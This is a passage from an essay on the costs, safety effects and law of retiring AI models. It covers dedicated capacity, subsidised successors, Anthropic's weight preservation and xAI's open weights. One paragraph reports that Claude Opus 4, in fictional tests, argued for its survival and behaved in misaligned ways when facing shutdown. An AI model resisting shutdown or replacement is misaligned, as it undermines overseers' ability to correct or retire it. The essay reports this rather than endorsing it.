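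One unit of input capacity and one of output capacity on GPT-4o mini cost $4,918 for 30 days. That is 18 times the $270 this customer would pay for the million emails at the model's ordinary price. The two units could handle about ten times as many emails if the emails arrived evenly around the clock. For a fine-tuned GPT-4o mini, the minimum doubles to $9,836. Paying that for a few months could still be cheaper than rebuilding the application in a hurry.

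Individual users could afford dedicated capacity only by sharing the cost. In *Request for Continued Access to o1-2024-12-17 via Vercel AI Gateway*, a user of OpenAI's o1 asked Vercel to buy dedicated capacity before the model's October shutdown and resell it. The user offered to pay premium rates, join a waiting list or commit to a special plan for old models.

The idea isn't financially absurd. One unit each of input and output capacity on GPT-4o also costs $4,918 for 30 days. Split among 250 people, that is about $20 each, close to the price of an ordinary ChatGPT subscription. Each person could get 48 replies of 300 tokens a day, with about 3,600 tokens of instructions and earlier conversation included each time. That is a short memory for a companion, and the group would need more capacity if everyone chatted in the evening.

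The reseller would also have to replace the safeguards that these people had in ChatGPT, which OpenAI could make a condition of the sale.

### Anthropic's preserved models

Anthropic has made the most explicit plans for retired models to return. In November 2025, it committed to preserving the weights of all its publicly released models, and of models it uses heavily in-house from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. Stored weights don't help displaced users, who can't query them, but they would let Anthropic restore access later. Anthropic says it hopes to make past models publicly available again "at some point".

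Anthropic's concerns about retiring models extend beyond the effects on users. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued for its own survival when it faced being shut down and replaced. It strongly preferred ethical means, but when the scenario offered none, its aversion to shutdown led to what Anthropic calls "concerning misaligned behaviors". Anthropic hopes that models will be less likely to act this way if retirement is less threatening to them. It also considers it possible, though speculative, that models have morally relevant experiences or preferences. Anthropic therefore interviews models about their development and use when it deprecates them, and records their preferences without promising to act on them.

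Anthropic retired Claude 3 Opus in January 2026 but still offers access to it. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, all paid subscribers can use the model in the Claude app, and developers can apply for API access, which the company intends to "grant liberally". Anthropic also gave the model a newsletter after it expressed interest in sharing its "musings". The title of The Decoder's article, *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models*, suggests a less favorable view of this treatment.

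Anthropic kept Claude 3 Opus available after retirement because many users loved it and researchers found it interesting. It hasn't promised to do the same for other models, because its costs rise roughly in line with the number of models it serves. Its reasons for keeping Opus are good, but they favor a different group from the customers who leave over price. Claude 3 Opus was one of Anthropic's most expensive models, while Claude 3 Haiku, whose retirement quadrupled some customers' bills, has no similar exception.

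### Help for people attached to a model

People attached to a model often care little about price, so a cheap successor won't keep them with the provider. Claude Sonnet 3.6's answers in a trial interview before its retirement included a request that Anthropic give more support to users who had come to value a particular model. Anthropic then published a support page with advice on moving between models. OpenAI lets ChatGPT users adjust the tone of its newer models. Both measures cost little, but neither company seems to have published evidence that they work.

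More time alone may not be enough. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for about six months, and many users were just as opposed to losing it at the end. The extra months might help more if users could try the successor with the same memories and instructions while the old model was still available, and switch back when something felt wrong. Organisations already have some of this flexibility. OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* says that administrators can switch on any older models still available during a transition. Individual users, who are more likely to have an AI companion, have no administrator who can do this for them.

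OpenAI could also have avoided offending GPT-4o's users. Wu recounts that the company had GPT-4o write its own eulogy during the GPT-5 launch demonstration, and that an OpenAI technical staff member later posted that they hoped the model "dies soon". People who thought they were losing a companion were unlikely to trust OpenAI's advice about what to use next.

### A cheap successor before the old model goes

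If Anthropic had kept Claude 3 Haiku running until Haiku 5.5 came out in October 2026, customers with short prompts would not have faced a price gap, so they would have had no reason to leave over price.

Anthropic could instead have sold Haiku 4.5 to existing Haiku 3 customers at the old price until October. For the million emails, it would have given up as much as $1,500 a month in revenue. The real cost would have been lower if Haiku 4.5's list price included a profit, and zero for any customer who would otherwise have left.

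Some of Amazon's customers avoided the gap by luck. According to AWS's *Claude 3 Haiku*, the model ran until September 10 in most regions and until November 27 in Canada, so Canadian customers still had it when Haiku 5.5 came out. However, Anthropic could charge them more from October 15.

Microsoft already promises customers an overlap, usually letting them test a replacement about 90 days before the old model retires, but it makes no promise about the replacement's price. A provider could also promise not to retire a small-tier model until a replacement that costs no more per task has been on sale for three months. That promise would need a quality test too, because one company that reads scanned documents found Google's similarly priced replacement less accurate.

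Keeping cheap, safeguarded models available would help customers with simple, high-volume work, who faced the largest price increases in 2026. It would not help a company that wants to keep its data on its own machines, or someone who finds the successor model too cautious.

### A standing low-price or free tier

A provider could also promise to always sell some general-purpose model below a stated price, even as it retires individual models. OpenAI described GPT-6 Luna's price as permanent, but that protects customers only while Luna is available. The broader promise would let a business plan several years ahead without worrying about each retirement.

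The promise would cost providers little now. OpenAI and Anthropic already sell small models that would handle the million emails for a list price of about $200, so a ceiling of $300 would require no subsidy. The promise would start to cost providers money if competition weakened or chips became scarcer, which is when customers would need it.

Free tiers serve a different group, mainly students and hobbyists. These tiers are of little use to a clinic, which can't let Google use patients' records to improve its products.

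Keeping a cheap tier available also helps safety only if that tier is well protected. F5 found GPT-5.4 nano about as easy to attack as some open-weight models, so persuading a customer not to switch to one of those models might have done little for safety. Providers could publish safety results for their cheapest model as well as their flagship, so that customers can see how much protection the low price includes.

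### What a subsidy buys

If a provider does sell a model below cost to hold its users, a simple way to judge the result is:

cost per displacement prevented = yearly subsidy ÷ users who stay because of it

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10,000 people use a provider's cheapest model. The provider wants to replace it with a successor that costs more to run. Selling the successor at the old price would lose the provider $10 per user each month, or $1.2 million a year in total.

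A $1.2 million subsidy costs $120 per user if spread across all 10,000 users, but most of them might have stayed without it. If 9,000 would have paid the higher price, the subsidy keeps only 1,000 people, at $1,200 each. If 9,900 would have paid, it keeps 100, at $12,000 each.

We can use the earlier invented harm rates to estimate what the provider gets for this money. Those rates were 20 serious incidents a year per 100,000 users on the old model, 10 on the successor and 60 on the destination model. The table assumes that the low price keeps everyone who would otherwise leave.

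| Users who would leave if the price rose | Cost per displacement prevented | Yearly incidents: successor at full price | Yearly incidents: successor at old price | Yearly incidents: old model kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | $400 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | $1,200 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 100 | $12,000 | 1.05 | 1.0 | 2.0 |

If 1,000 users might leave, the cheap successor prevents half an incident a year, at a cost of $2.4 million per incident prevented. If only 100 might leave, the cost is $24 million per incident, and the provider could probably do more good by spending the money on better safeguards.

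In every row, keeping the old model on sale prevents less harm than offering a cheap successor. When 1,000 or fewer people would leave, it also prevents less harm than raising the price, because it keeps at least 9,000 people on a less safe model to stop the rest from leaving. These results depend on the successor being safer. If the two models were equally safe, keeping the old one would prevent as much harm as a cheap successor.

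Nobody outside the companies can replace the invented numbers with real ones. At Kim's 8% switching rate, 800 users would leave and preventing each departure would cost $1,500, but that rate includes moves to other models with strong safeguards. Preventing those moves gains little, so the cost per harmful move prevented would be higher.

A provider can lower the cost by offering the old price only to customers who are likely to leave without it. If it limited the discount to 2,000 customers facing the steepest increases, and 800 of them would otherwise have left, the subsidy would cost $240,000, or $300 per displacement prevented. However, customers would learn to get the discount by threatening to leave.

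A discount open to everyone also attracts new users. If 5,000 joined, the subsidy would rise to $1.8 million, and the cost per displacement prevented would rise from $1,200 to $1,800. But some newcomers might come from services with weaker safeguards, as some of GPT-5.6 Luna's new users may have done after its price cut, and the discount would protect them too.

### Publishing a retired model's weights

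A company can also publish a retired model's weights. xAI released Grok 1 this way in 2024 and Grok 2.5, its top model the year before, in August 2025, according to The Decoder's *xAI has released Grok 2 as an open model*. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, said Grok 3 would follow in about six months. He repeated the promise in February 2026, according to TechBriefly's *Elon Musk confirms xAI will open source Grok 3 model* (2026), but xAI doesn't seem to have released Grok 3 since.

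Publishing a model costs the company little, because users supply the hardware. Techzine's *xAI makes Grok 2.5 open source* says the download is about 500 GB and a full installation needs eight GPUs, the specialised chips that run AI models, with at least 40 GB of memory each. Universities and companies could run such a model themselves, but most people who miss a chatbot would have to rely on someone else to host it.

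Open-sourcing a model, as xAI did with Grok 2.5, is an odd way to keep users from moving to weaker safeguards, because everyone who keeps using the model now has a version whose safeguards they or their host can remove. xAI's licence allows free use for research and non-commercial projects and forbids using Grok 2.5 to train other large models, but it provides no way to monitor conversations or block answers. Outlook Business' *Elon Musk's xAI Open-Sources Grok 2.5* also mentions hateful and conspiratorial output from earlier Grok versions.

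The risk of publicly releasing a retired model's weights depends on the model. An old model gives criminals little extra help if they can already download a more capable one, as they can in GPT-4o's case. GPT-4o would be a greater danger to people prone to delusions or emotional dependence, who could keep using it indefinitely without ChatGPT's protections. OpenAI could reduce that risk by giving the weights only to vetted researchers, or to a public institution that runs the model for them. Researchers could then study why people became so attached to GPT-4o without OpenAI putting it back on general sale.

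### Chips, upkeep and abuse

Old models occupy scarce chips even when few people use them. Grok 2.5, for example, would need eight GPUs whether it had one customer or a thousand. OpenAI has begun selling guaranteed capacity to large customers during the shortage, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Turns AI’s Capacity Crunch Into a New Enterprise Offering*, so a provider could earn money by using an old model's hardware for something else.

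This objection is strongest for large models with few users. A small-tier model needs less hardware and may pay for itself if many customers still use it. For a large model, a provider could reduce the cost by loading it for a few hours a week to process saved requests. That would suit a researcher repeating an experiment, but not someone who wants to talk to a companion. AWS closes ageing models to new customers and may cut off existing customers after 15 days without use, so it can use less hardware as people leave.

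Safeguards also need upkeep, because attackers keep finding new ways around a model's refusals. A company that serves ten models has to test its defences on all ten. Much of this work can be shared, since one filter can check requests to several models. But an old model may fail in ways that its successor doesn't, and experienced safety staff are scarce. This is another reason to prefer one cheap, current model to a long list of old ones.

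Keeping a model with known faults on sale brings legal risk. OpenAI already faces lawsuits over ChatGPT users who died or had breakdowns. If it kept selling GPT-4o after its own officials had called the harm difficult to contain, plaintiffs could argue that it knew about the danger. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products put on the market after December 9, 2026, treats software as a product and covers medically recognised psychological harm. It can also hold a maker responsible for failing to provide safety updates. A company that brought back an old model in Europe would have to consider whether the new rules applied to it. The legal risk is much lower for a model used for tasks such as sorting invoices.

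Cheap access could also help spammers and other abusers, particularly those who need millions of answers. Spending limits for new accounts, identity checks for heavy users and labels that trace violations to one person would make abuse harder. Abusers who can't get past these controls may move to an open-weight model, but they had that option before the subsidy. A subsidised tier without such controls would be harder to justify.

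The remaining objection is that competition already keeps cheap, safeguarded models available. By October 2026, it had led two companies with strong safeguards to each sell a very cheap small model, though nobody required them to. But competition didn't prevent the gap of almost six months after Claude 3 Haiku's retirement, and Google's cheapest current model still costs several times as much as the one it shut down in June. A price ceiling would prevent another gap like this, and would cost the provider nothing as long as competition kept prices below the ceiling.

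### What the law requires

No law seems to specify how long a company must keep an AI model available. Wu cites Luo and Chen Ying Claude (2026), who describe the loss of a model as "dispossession" and argue that existing legal and ethical frameworks don't adequately address it. Some general laws cover parts of the problem.

The EU's 2019 Digital Content Directive covers changes that make an ongoing digital service more than slightly worse for a consumer. The company must give reasonable notice and let the consumer cancel without charge. The right to cancel does not apply if the consumer can keep the unchanged version at no extra cost, which gives companies a small incentive to offer it. A court would have to decide whether removing one model from ChatGPT counts as such a change. Even if it does, the right to cancel would make it easier for consumers to leave without making the service they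 move to any safer.

European banks have more protection. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, their contracts for critical technology services must include a transition period during which the supplier keeps the service running. The rule was written for the end of a contract, so it may not help a bank whose supplier retires one model while the contract continues.

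Competition law could restrict a subsidised tier. US federal courts treat low prices as predatory only if they are below cost and the company is likely to recover its losses later, a test the Supreme Court set out in *Brooke Group* in 1993. EU law restricts below-cost pricing by dominant companies. California's Unfair Practices Act is broader, banning below-cost sales and giveaways meant to injure competitors. A small model that covers its costs should raise none of these problems. A temporary discount for customers of a retired model would be easier to defend than a permanent below-cost price for everyone, because its purpose is to keep existing customers through a change the provider imposed.
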